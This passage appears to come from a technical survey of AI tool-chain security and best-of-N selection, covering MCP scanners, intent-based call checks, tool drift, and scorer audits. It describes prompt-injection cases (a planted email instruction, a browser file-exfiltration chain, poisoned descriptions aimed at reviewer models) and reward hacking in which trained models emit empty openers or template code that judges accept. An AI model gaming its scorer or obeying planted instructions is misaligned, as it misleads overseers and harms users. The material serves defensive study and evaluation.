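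*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SCAN-MCP, a system for finding such chains. Ordinary code analysis traces calls between functions, but neither of these tools calls the other. The model or the user runs them in sequence, so SCAN-MCP has to work out which sequences are possible.

SCAN-MCP first locates the code behind each tool. A language model then summarises what the tool does, what data it takes in and what risky operations it performs. For every ordered pair of tools, A and B, SCAN-MCP uses a language model to check whether A's output or side effects could feed B, for example through a file, a database record or a shared setting. It also checks whether A could create a condition that B needs. If either answer is yes, SCAN-MCP records a link from A to B.

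Ordinary code then searches the links for chains of up to four tools. A chain must start with untrusted input, end in an operation that could do damage, and pass data across at least one link. For each remaining chain, a language model drafts an attack and predicts its effect.

The order of a pair matters, because writing a file and then running it is different from doing the reverse. With *n* tools there are *n* × (*n* − 1) ordered pairs, so 20 tools form 380. At ten minutes per pair, a person would need 63 hours to review them. On a server with 22 tools, SCAN-MCP took 0.44 seconds and cost $0.0004 per pair. At that rate, 380 pairs would take under three minutes and cost about 16 cents. The number of possible chains grows quickly with their length, and 20 tools form 116,280 ordered sequences of four.

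SCAN-MCP examines only chains within a single server. If the 20 tools came from two servers with ten tools each, 200 of the 380 pairs would cross between servers, and SCAN-MCP would check none of them.

### How many of the 27,123 findings are real

Zha and colleagues ran SCAN-MCP on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, collected between April and July 2025. It produced 27,123 reported findings, of which 8,422 (31%) involved chains of tools. Each reported finding is an attack that a language model drafted and that passed automatic checks, but nobody has tried most of these attacks.

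To measure how many findings were real, the researchers randomly sampled 100 servers and tested all 150 findings for them by hand in isolated virtual machines. They counted a finding as confirmed if the predicted effect occurred, such as a particular file appearing. They confirmed 105 of 130 single-tool findings and 19 of 20 chains, or 124 of 150 findings overall (83%). When they ran only the last tool in each of the 19 confirmed chains, the effect never occurred, which is good evidence that the earlier tools were necessary.

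In one confirmed chain, an agent using a server that controls a web browser could open an attacker's website, click its upload button and send the attacker a private file from the user's computer. The developer at first considered the problem out of scope, then fixed it about two weeks later.

The 83% confirmation rate may not hold for all 27,123 findings. The sample had 1.5 findings per server, compared with 2.7 overall, and only 13% of the sampled findings were chains. Servers with at least 50 tools produced 31% of all chain findings but none of the chain findings in the sample, so the confirmation rate for large servers is unknown.

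SCAN-MCP also misses many real flaws. On the same 100 servers, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard produced 191 findings. Only 70 were real, but SCAN-MCP had missed 43 of those. When the researchers switched off SCAN-MCP's filters, they confirmed 44 more flaws but also got 325 more findings that they could not confirm. An audit team with enough staff to check the extra findings might reasonably switch off the filters or run several scanners.

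These 27,123 findings concern security flaws in tools whose owners are honest. Zha and colleagues consider an outside attacker who misuses the tools, so the total does not measure how many tools are poisoned or return false information.

### Checking each call against the user's task

A scanner examines a tool before anyone uses it, without knowing what a user will ask for. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, instead checks each call against the user's task. ("Least privilege" is the security principle of giving a program only the permissions its job needs.)

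Before the agent reads any tool results, a language model turns the user's request and the list of tools into a plan. The plan names the tools the task needs, the order of steps where it matters, and any details the request specifies, such as a recipient. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against the plan.

In one test, a user wanted a summary of a networking event and the email addresses of the people invited. The event's description contained a planted instruction to send an email to an attacker. The plan included only calendar and contact lookups, so the check blocked the email. The plan already existed when the agent read the planted text, so the text could not alter it.

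Shavit replayed recorded runs of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o on 76 tasks, such as office work and banking. Without the check, 45.7% of attacks succeeded. The full check reduced this to 3.3%, but it also raised an objection in 40% of the tasks that contained no attack. Many of these false alarms were harmless lookups, so Shavit also tried exempting tools that only read the user's own data. The table gives percentages, counting an attack as stopped if the check caught its first harmful step:

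| What the check enforced | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks flagged or blocked | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7 | – | – |
| Planned tools | 9.6 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Planned tools and details | 4.3 | 32.9 | 16.2 |
| Planned tools, details and order | 2.0 | 40.4 | 31.1 |
| Planned tools and details, lookups exempt | 4.3 | 25.4 | 8.8 |

The last version looks like the best compromise. Enforcing the order of steps stopped few additional attacks but blocked many more harmless tasks, and exempting lookups did not increase the number of successful attacks.

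The check is fast. Writing the plan took about 3.6 seconds per task, and each comparison took about 6 millionths of a second. Shavit also had a reasoning model review the flagged calls, which took another 3.6 seconds per call. When lookups were exempt and no order was enforced, the review reduced the share of harmless tasks with a flag from 27.6% to 21.1% in a single set of plans. The reviewer let through none of the 226 harmful calls it examined.

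These results are from replays, which assume that a blocked agent gives up instead of finding another route. They also come from an older agent. When Shavit tried the same type of attack on GPT-5.2 with no defence, it failed in all 20 runs. A simpler defence, in which a language model selects the relevant tools before the agent starts, had already cut the rate of successful attacks on the older agent to 6.5% without reducing the number of tasks it completed.

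Static scanning and per-call checking work best together because each covers a gap in the other. Per-call checking can stop a harmful action that no scanner could predict from the tool's code. But Shavit assumes the tool list is trustworthy, and the language model that writes the plan reads the tools' descriptions. A poisoned description could therefore lead the model to add an unnecessary tool to the plan, unless a scan caught it first.

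Neither method would catch a false answer to the wine question. The plan would allow a web search, the search tool would work normally, and the model could read a page containing an error and repeat it without making any suspicious tool calls.

### When an approved tool changes

With version pinning, an application uses only the version of a tool that the auditors approved. This works well for software that runs on the user's machine, where the application can compare the code's hash with the approved one. But the owner of a remote service can change the program without updating its description or version number.

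Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, measured how often tools' responses change while their version numbers stay fixed. They sent the same questions to 59 tools eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools' responses differed from the original ones by more than normal variation. Three were weather tools with updated content, and three gave different error messages after a reinstallation brought in a newer supporting library. The seventh recommended pages of Amazon's cloud documentation, and by day 55 its results no longer resembled the approved ones. None of the changes looked malicious, but none could be detected from the version number.

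ProbeID, the researchers' partial remedy, stores a tool's answers to up to 512 questions at approval and later asks a secret random selection of them again. The selection is secret because a dishonest tool that knew the questions could answer only those correctly. If such a tool still gives the approved answer to a share ρ of all questions, and any difference counts as a failure, then *m* secret questions expose it with probability 1 − ρ<sup>*m*</sup>. If ρ is 95%, 20 questions give a 64% chance of detection and 60 questions give 95%.

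ProbeID depends on its stored questions testing the behaviour that has changed. In a test with altered tools, wrong values reached the agent in 15 of 16 tasks without ProbeID and in 9 with it. All the remaining errors came from two tools whose stored questions did not test the altered behaviour. The agent's measured task success was 100% throughout, so an operator who watched only that score would not have noticed the errors.

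Pinning also preserves whatever the auditors overlooked. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), a malicious release with a valid signature and a pinned version still leaked data in 9 of 15 runs. Narrower permissions help, but they have to limit which data a tool can access as well as where it can send that data. Another malicious tool in the same study saved items from earlier calls and added them to a request to an approved text-recognition service. Restricting which addresses the tool could contact did not stop the leak in any trial, but running a separate copy of it for each call, with access only to the items that call needed, did.

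### When the tool works and the content is false

A tool can pass an audit and still return false information. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5 was given a false code in an artificial assignment task. The model adopted the code in 14 of 24 trials when a tool returned it, but in none of 22 when an earlier assistant message stated it. Scanning the tool's software could not have prevented this, because the error was in the content the tool returned.

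Known-answer tests are less useful for web search than for a medicines database, because search results vary with the date and the wording of the query. A good result for one antibiotic on Monday is weak evidence about another on Friday. Auditors could instead run a large set of medical questions in several wordings and on several days, and measure how often the official leaflet appears near the top of the results. Even a high rate would not guarantee a good result for any one search.

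A source record stores the query, the time, the page's address and the text the model received. When something goes wrong, investigators can use the record to find out whether the page was wrong or the model misread it. A link alone isn't enough, since the page may have changed. The record doesn't make the page accurate, and it is useful only if the operator keeps logging during ordinary use.

Requiring independent sources can stop one planted page from deciding the answer. In the tests on school science questions, adding a helpful source undid most of the damage from a misleading one. But software that counts links will treat two health sites that copy the same press release as two independent sources. For questions about medicines, restricting the search to official leaflets and a few medical references would probably be safer, although the chatbot would leave more questions unanswered.

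### Reviewers that can be misled

Many of these checks use a language model as a reviewer, and an attacker can write text aimed at that reviewer. In MCP-Guard's final stage, a language model reads a tool's description and classifies it as safe, unsafe or uncertain. A poisoned description could include a passage meant to influence that verdict. The risk is realistic, since in the experiments on fake reasoning, phrases that only looked like reasoning swayed models acting as judges.

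Shavit limits this risk by never showing the reviewer any tool results, and by keeping the flag if the review fails. The reviewer still reads the details of the flagged call, which may contain the attacker's words, and Shavit did not test attacks aimed at the reviewer. Without the tool results, the reviewer also cannot check where a suspicious address came from, so it leaves some harmless calls flagged.

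Physical evidence is harder to fake. Zha and colleagues used language models to propose attacks, but had a person confirm that the predicted effect had occurred. Checking by hand is practical for 150 findings but far too slow for every call in a busy system.

A human approver may not see the same text the model receives, so the approval screen should show that exact text and the full details of the tool call. Narrower permissions reduce the harm when any reviewer makes a mistake. If the antibiotic chatbot can only search and read, a planted instruction cannot make it send money or delete a record, though the chatbot may still give the wrong advice about the wine.

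## How choosing answers by score goes wrong

An attacker can mislead a language model that reviews tool calls, but a scorer that rates answers can fail without an attacker. A system that drafts many answers and returns the one with the highest score tends to pick answers that the scorer has mistakenly rated too high. This happens even when the developer wants the scorer to reward truth, which was not the aim of the scorer that picked the most persuasive of 12 replies.

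### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose a best-of-N system writes N independent drafts of an answer. Each draft *y* has a true quality *q*(*y*), which nobody knows at the time, and a score *s*(*y*). The scorer's error is *e*(*y*) = *s*(*y*) − *q*(*y*), which is positive when the score is too high.

Choosing the draft with the highest score selects both for quality and for scoring errors in the draft's favour. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out the simplest case, in which quality (*q*) and error (*e*) are independent and both follow a bell curve. The share of the winner's lead that comes from quality is then, on average, Var(*q*) / (Var(*q*) + Var(*e*)). If the two vary equally, a draft that scores 3 points above average is on average only 1.5 points better. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf,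 Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

Errors of this kind make the score too optimistic, but more drafts still help, because true quality keeps rising along with the score. Quality falls only when the errors are concentrated among the highest scores. Suppose an answer's quality equals its score percentile, from 0 to 1, except that answers with the top 5% of scores are worthless. The highest-scoring of N drafts then has an expected quality of N/(N + 1) × 0.95<sup>N+1</sup>, which is 0.45 with one draft, 0.62 with four, 0.39 with 16 and 0.04 with 64. Over the same range, the chosen answer's average score percentile rises from 0.50 to 0.98, so an operator who watched only the scores would think the system was improving.

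### Divergence and the curve of 2022

Researchers measure how strongly a system selects by its divergence from the original model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, it takes the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made that answer, and averages this over the answers the system returns. For best-of-N, the divergence is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

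with natural logarithms. The formula gives 0.64 for four drafts, 3.17 for 64 and 5.9 for 1,000. It comes from treating every answer as individually rare and every score as different. The winner's score percentile *u* then has density N*u*<sup>N−1</sup>, and the average logarithm of that density is the formula above.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers and the scorer prefers one, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, however many drafts the system writes. The formula therefore suits long, free-form answers better than yes-or-no answers.

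Gao and colleagues used this measure to plot what happens to quality as selection gets stronger. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a large reward model played the part of the human and supplied the labels for training smaller scorers. With *d* for the square root of the divergence, the gain in true quality closely followed

R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement, and β measures how fast the scorer's errors reduce it. Quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and then declines. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger scorers and more training data improved results, but scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

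The formula implies that every scorer with a positive β eventually does harm. But it describes experiments with GPT-3 models, in which the "true" quality was another model's score. Later work has found more varied results.

### When more drafts keep helping

Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways true quality can change as N grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call a rise followed by a fall *inference-time reward hacking*, and the point where the decline begins the *hacking threshold*. The title of their theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result, since steady improvement is one of the four patterns. The theorem is also too general in allowing at most one turning point for any bounded measure of quality, because best-of-N can have two if quality goes up, down and up again as the score rises.

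*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows what decides between these patterns for questions with a right answer. The system succeeds only if its highest-scoring right draft beats its highest-scoring wrong one. With two drafts, the result depends on whether right or wrong drafts usually score higher. With thousands, only the extreme scores matter, and the kind of draft whose scores vary more produces more of those.

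Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves with means μ<sub>c</sub> and μ<sub>w</sub> and standard deviations σ<sub>c</sub> and σ<sub>w</sub>. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. The best wrong draft catches up with the best right one at roughly

N* = exp[(μ<sub>c</sub> − μ<sub>w</sub>)² / (2(σ<sub>w</sub> − σ<sub>c</sub>)²)]

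Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. N* is then about 7 if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, but about 3,000 if it is 1.25. So a small difference in spread determines whether an operator would ever notice the problem. N* gives only a rough scale, because its formula ignores the share of drafts that are right. When right answers have the wider spread, or the same spread and a higher mean, accuracy eventually approaches 100%, though much more slowly than with a perfect scorer. If right answers have the wider spread but a lower mean, accuracy falls before it rises.

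More drafts can also stop helping without doing any harm. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, report that the improvement a scorer can support grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer and K is the divergence from the original model. Once K passes about log M, stronger selection adds no further improvement. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the ceiling by only about 41%. They tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people, and the law fitted with an R² of 97% to 99%.

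### A scorer that only accepts or rejects

Some scorers accept or reject an answer instead of giving it a number. A system can then keep drafting until the scorer accepts an answer. This method has its own limit, though it sounds safer than picking the answer with the top score.

Suppose a share *p* of drafts is correct, and the scorer accepts correct drafts at rate *t* and wrong ones at rate *f*. A draft is both correct and accepted with probability *pt*, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. Accepted drafts are therefore correct with probability

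*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A scorer that is right 95% of the time on both correct and wrong drafts has *t* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.05. If half the drafts are correct, 95% of the drafts it accepts are correct. If only one draft in 50 is correct, 28% of the drafts it accepts are correct, because there are so many wrong drafts that the 5% it accepts outnumber the correct ones.

Drawing more drafts does not raise the share of accepted answers that are correct. Let *a* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* be the chance that the scorer accepts any one draft. The system returns a correct answer on the *k*th try with probability (1 − *a*)<sup>*k*−1</sup>*pt*. Summing over all *k* gives *pt*/*a*, the same ratio as before. Extra tries only make it more likely that the user gets some answer. When one draft in 50 is correct, the user gets a wrong answer 4.9% of the time if the system allows one try, 36% if it allows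 ten, and 72% if it keeps drawing until the scorer accepts a draft.

When some questions are easy and others are hard, allowing more tries lowers the accuracy of the answers users receive. Suppose half the questions are like the first case and half like the second. With one try each, 87% of accepted answers are correct, because the scorer rejects nearly everything on the hard questions. With unlimited tries, every question eventually gets an accepted answer, and only 61% of those answers are correct.

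In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that wrong programs can pass the tests used to select them. They accepted programs using a set of standard software tests, then used a more thorough set to check which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. The researchers then assigned a penalty to wrong programs, since a hidden bug can do more damage than a missing program. The best number of tries was often below 10, even though the calculation put no penalty on computation. In some cases where the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the benefit of a correct one, the best number was zero.

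The formula also shows that when only one draft in 50 is correct, false acceptances are the scorer error to fix first. A scorer that accepts every correct draft raises the accuracy of accepted answers only from 28% to 29%, while cutting false acceptances from 5% to 0.5% raises it to 79%. Trying again works well for formal proofs because a program that checks them accepts essentially no wrong ones, but no such program exists for the question about wine and antibiotics.

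### Rare flaws in a large pool

If a flaw appears in one draft in 100, a system that writes a single answer shows it to about 1% of users. With 64 independent drafts, the chance that at least one contains the flaw is 1 − 0.99<sup>64</sup>, or 47%. If the scorer always ranks flawed drafts highest, nearly half of users receive one. Drafts that rely on the same misleading web page are not independent, though, and may all have the flaw.

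Choosing answers by score can still go wrong when unsafe drafts are filtered out first. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied systems in which a safety model rejects some drafts and a reward model picks the highest-scoring of the rest. The safety model sometimes lets an unsafe draft through, and the reward model may then rank it first.

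Researchers had a small open model write 256 responses to each of 714 prompts from tests of harmful behaviour. Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta, filtered the responses, and a reward model called Beaver chose among those that passed. A separate classifier then judged whether the chosen response was unsafe. With one response per prompt, 9.1% of those that passed the filter were unsafe, and with 256, 13.4% of the chosen responses were. When the researchers replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept everything else the same, the rate with 256 responses was 6.8%.

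The difference came entirely from the ranking. With either reward model, the system had only unsafe responses to choose from in 1.6% of cases. In another 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork, an unsafe response ranked above at least one safe one. The safety filter's error rate is therefore not enough to judge how safe the whole system is. These prompts were meant to provoke harmful answers, so the rates would presumably be lower in ordinary use.

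In theory the effect can be much larger. Wachi and colleagues simulated a filter that let through one unsafe answer for every 39 safe ones, then a reward model that scored the unsafe ones more erratically. The unsafe share of chosen answers rose from 2.3% with one draft to 99.96% with 8,192. They also proved that selection can make an unsafe choice almost certain even when the filter and the reward model both have tiny average errors. Their analysis assumes independent drafts. A system that revises its drafts in response to scores might amplify the errors further, but they did not test one.

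### Judges that accept empty answers

The scorers in these calculations make errors at a fixed rate. Real ones can have a blind spot that almost any draft could exploit.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a blind spot in a language-model judge when a training run collapsed. They were rewarding a model whenever the judge marked its answer as matching a reference answer. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and many were just openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge kept accepting them even though it had the reference answer.

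The researchers then tried ten empty responses, including a blank space, a colon and "Thought process:", on a range of judges. The table gives the percentage of cases in which some of the judges accepted them on one set of questions from many subjects:

| Judge | Average of ten empty responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 28.9 |
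| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.7 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.1 |

Zhao and colleagues call the weakness pervasive, but o1 and Claude were far less affected than the large open models. Larger models were not necessarily more resistant, since the 72B version of Qwen did much worse than the 7B version. Asking a judge to reason step by step or taking a majority vote over several verdicts did not reliably help and sometimes made the problem worse. Giving the judge only the response and the reference answer, without the question, helped a good deal.

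The researchers also trained new judges on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 model-written solutions that were cut to their first sentence and labelled wrong. On the questions in the table, the new 7B judge accepted none of the empty responses, and its verdicts still agreed closely with people's. But on a different set of questions, a larger judge with the same training accepted a lone comma 5.1% of the time. The added examples also cover only openings, and a model might instead learn to end with a phrase that sounds like careful checking.

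A similar failure occurred during work on Gaia2, a test in which AI agents do jobs on a simulated smartphone. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) describe training an agent with the test's own scorer as the reward. In search tasks, the agent only had to send the user a final answer. It learned to fill that message with long strings of template code that contained no answer, and the scorer accepted them. The team added a second check of the message's style alone, whatever the task, and this stopped the exploit in later experiments.

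The finished scorer uses ordinary code to compare exact details, such as which email the agent replied to, and to check the order and timing of actions. It uses a language model judge only to compare free text. On 450 hand-labelled runs, 99% of the runs the scorer accepted were real successes, compared with 53% for a plain judge that received all the criteria in one prompt. The runs came from agents powered by various models on the test's tasks, so the 99% figure is not evidence of how well the scorer would work against an agent trained to beat it.

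V and colleagues explain that labelling each step of an answer by hand is slow, so many developers of step-by-step scorers use an automatic rule instead, which counts a step as correct if a model can still reach the right final answer from there. The rule therefore gives a good mark to a wrong step that the model later happens to correct.

### Accident, interference and gaming

A bad answer can win for three quite different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

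A bad answer may get a high score by accident. In the best-of-N experiments, nobody tried to fool the scorer and the models wrote as they normally would, but choosing the highest-scoring draft still picked out answers the scorer had overrated. Writing fewer drafts helps in this case because it lowers the chance that one of them is overrated.

An outsider who knows that a judge gives higher scores to answers containing a certain phrase could also put that phrase on a web page, hoping that the model copies it into its answer about wine. Cutting the number of drafts from eight to two would do little to prevent this, because both drafts could contain the phrase. The operator would have to keep untrusted text away from the judge or train the judge to ignore it.

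A model can game a scorer only if the scores change what it writes, such as through training or repeated revision. In the Gaia2 experiment, the agent produced some template code on its own, the judge rewarded it, and training made it more common. The remedy is to repair the scorer and then check whether the model learns to exploit another weakness during training, as the Gaia2 team did.

One winning answer is rarely enough to tell these causes apart, because any of them could produce the same empty phrase. The losing drafts help, since a phrase that appears in all of them suggests a shared source. It also helps to check how often the flaw has appeared over time, because an accidental flaw should stay about equally common while the model is unchanged, whereas training can make a rewarded flaw more common.

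### Choosing less greedily

If quality peaks at some number of drafts, the obvious remedy is to stop there. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, estimates where the peak is. It needs a sample of answers that have both a score and a measure of true quality, and it works in three steps:

1. Convert each score to a percentile *u*, and record the true quality *q*(*u*) of answers at that percentile.
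2. Use the density N*u*<sup>N−1</sup> to calculate how the expected quality of the winner changes with N.
3. Find the N at which another draft would neither help nor hurt, by solving ∫ *q*(*u*)(1 + N ln *u*)*u*<sup>N−1</sup> d*u* = 0, with *u* running from 0 to 1.

In the earlier example with worthless answers in the top 5%, the solution is 3.9, so the system should write four drafts.

HedgeTune can also adjust two gentler alternatives to best-of-N. Soft best-of-N picks a draft at random with probability proportional to e<sup>λ*s*</sup>, where *s* is the draft's score. At λ = 0 it ignores the scores, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of drafts and returns the one with the highest score. Its only setting is the average number of drafts, and adjusting that can bring it very close to the best possible trade-off between score and divergence.

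Khalaf and colleagues tested these methods on a simulated scorer that ranked its top 5% of answers in reverse order. With about 50 or more drafts, soft best-of-N with the right λ achieved about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-N. Tuning also prevented the decline with real scorers trained on partly wrong labels. As in most of this research, another reward model measured "true" quality.

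Someone would have to supply the true scores for the antibiotic chatbot's answers, for example by having pharmacists grade a few hundred of them. Using a stronger judge would be cheaper, but HedgeTune would then count answers as good when that judge missed their flaws. HedgeTune also chooses the setting based on an average over the sample, so the setting may be too high for questions that the scorer handles unusually badly.

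Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no true scores. It fits two bell curves to the drafts' scores, assumes the curve with the higher mean belongs to the right answers, and uses both curves to estimate N*. That assumption fails when the scorer gives wrong answers higher scores than right ones, which is when a warning would be most useful.

Wachi and colleagues tried a method that limits how far the system can favour any one response among those that pass the safety filter. With Beaver as the reward model, the method kept the unsafe rate closer to that of a random choice. With Skywork, the unsafe rate was 8.7%, compared with 6.8% for simply taking the top-scoring response, because Skywork already ranked unsafe responses lower.

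### When the system retrains on its own scores

All these remedies assume that the model stays the same. If a system also retrains on its scores while in use, the drafts it produces change too, and errors can compound.

Suppose a system writes eight drafts, returns the one with the highest score, and then trains the model on the answers it selected. If 1% of drafts have a flaw that always gets the top score, 7.7% of the selected answers will have it. If the trained model then produces the flaw at exactly that rate, 47% of the answers selected in the next round will have it, and 99.4% in the round after that. Two rounds with eight drafts have the same effect as one round with 64, and three rounds have the same effect as one with 512. Real training would not copy the selected answers so exactly, but the example shows how a system could reach a dangerous level of selection without writing many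 drafts at once.

In ordinary best-of-N, an answer that the original model gives with probability *r* can win at most N × *r* of the time, because the system still has to draw it. Training removes this limit by making the answer more likely. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model step by step towards higher scores, moved the model much further from the original than best-of-N did. At the same score, however, the two methods behaved fairly similarly, and true quality reached a higher peak under reinforcement learning before declining.

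Test-time reinforcement learning rewards a model for giving its own most common answer, so the model in effect scores itself. If 60% of its drafts wrongly call the wine harmless, the majority answer will probably be wrong, and training will then raise that percentage. Eventually all the drafts agree, and the operator no longer sees the disagreement that might have been a warning. Li and colleagues note that labels a system makes for itself can become less accurate as its tasks get harder, so the method may be least reliable where users most need help.

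The collapsed training run and the Gaia2 exploit both happened during development, when researchers could stop the run and repair the judge. If a system retrains while people use it, those users would receive the empty or wrong answers until the problem was fixed. A HedgeTune setting would also go out of date, because it depends on how scores relate to quality in a particular model's drafts. The operator would need new true scores after each substantial update, although systems are trained on their own votes largely to avoid needing such labels.

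## What an audit of evaluation signals can check and what it misses

Operators need to know how a scorer goes wrong before they can choose a safe number of drafts or decide whether to use the scorer at all. An audit can measure the scorer's errors before anyone relies on its scores. A scorer can agree well with experts' grades and still pick bad answers, so auditors also have to look for bad answers that it scores highly.

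### Six checks

| Check | What auditors would do for the chatbot | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Write down what a high score should mean, such as safe and correct advice | Something important that the definition leaves out |
| 2. Agreement | Compare scores with pharmacists' grades, or with exact answers where they exist | Rare errors, and errors the pharmacists also make |
| 3. Types of error | Count wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected, separately for easy and hard questions | Kinds of question that the sample lacks |
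| 4. Stability | Reword answers without changing their meaning, and swap their order | A mistake the scorer makes every time |
| 5. Search | Try to write wrong answers that score highly | Tricks nobody thought of |
| 6. Pressure | Raise the number of drafts from 1 to 64 and have pharmacists grade the winners | Failures beyond the largest number tested |

Developers often judge an AI grader by a single figure, the overall correlation between its scores and reference labels. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that this figure can mislead. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Picking the top-scoring answer achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have.

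The overall correlation was higher because some prompts got poor answers from every model. A judge that gives all of those answers low scores will agree with the labels more often, but that does not help it choose among four answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of comparisons ended in a tie. When it compared two answers directly, it captured 61% of the possible improvement, up from 21% when it scored them separately. But some of those pairs were very easy, and the gain did not always carry over to choosing among four answers.

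An agreement rate also doesn't show which way a scorer errs. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested scorers that use a rubric, a checklist of criteria for each question. On medical questions, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of three stronger models on 82.9% of criteria, wrongly accepted 10.3% and wrongly rejected 6.8%. These are shares of all its judgements, so they understate how often the credits it gave were wrong. If answers actually met a quarter of the criteria, 36% of those credits would be wrong.

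Auditors need these error rates separately for hard questions, because false acceptances matter most where few drafts are correct. Answers that are close in quality are also harder to compare. Among pairs that GPT-5 had scored equally, a direct comparison picked the better answer 94% of the time when the labels were far apart, but 66% when they were close.

A scorer can be consistent without being useful. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) reports a study of 102 cases that passed every test with clones, which check for differences where there should be none, but did not pass either strict test of usefulness. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes judges that consistently reward tidy style and underrate defects. Rewording an answer would not reveal this bias if every version was equally tidy.

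Changing a judge's procedure can matter more than changing the wording of its instructions. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) cites an experiment in which a judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers even when told to reason step by step, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before seeing the candidate. The paper also found that ordinary best-of-N selection could exploit a judge's default settings on a coding task, and that committing first prevented this in both runs. But it describes the failure as more reproducible than the fix, and a judge that commits to a wrong answer may accept drafts with the same mistake.

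### An audit with an exact reference

When a scorer and a pharmacist disagree, either may be wrong. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* by using a task for which a program can compute the correct score exactly. They wanted to identify a dangerous scorer before anyone trained a model against it.

The task was to explain why a set of rules allowed or blocked an AI agent's tool call. The decision depended on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and whether the data included passwords. These have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all and find every minimal reason for a decision. A minimal reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision whatever the other features are, and which would no longer do so if any feature were removed from the set.

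An explanation's true score combines precision, P, and recall, R. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to a minimal reason, and recall is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation cites. The score is 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. One explanation cited eight features, only three of which belonged to a minimal reason. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, for a score of 0.55.

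The researchers then built flawed scorers. The sufficiency scorer checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Others checked only recall, looked only at the final decision, misread features at random, or used outdated rules. Another used a language model to read the explanation.

To audit them, the researchers wrote six kinds of probe explanation for each of 60 situations:

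- one that cited exactly the right features
- one that cited half of them
- one that cited every feature
- one that gave only the decision
- one that gave the wrong decision
- one that cited only irrelevant features

The audit calculated two figures for each scorer. The selection error is how often the scorer prefers the worse of two explanations. A tie counts as half an error, so 0.5 is no better than choosing at random. The signed gap is the average score minus the average true score, and a scorer with a positive gap is called "optimistic".

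Finally, they trained a model with four billion parameters against each scorer for 150 steps, while the exact scorer kept track of its true score. The model started at 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from two training runs:

| Scorer used in training | Selection error | Signed gap | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Groups some features together | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
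| Outdated rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Misreads 5% of features | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Language model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Misreads 30% of features | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Final decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |

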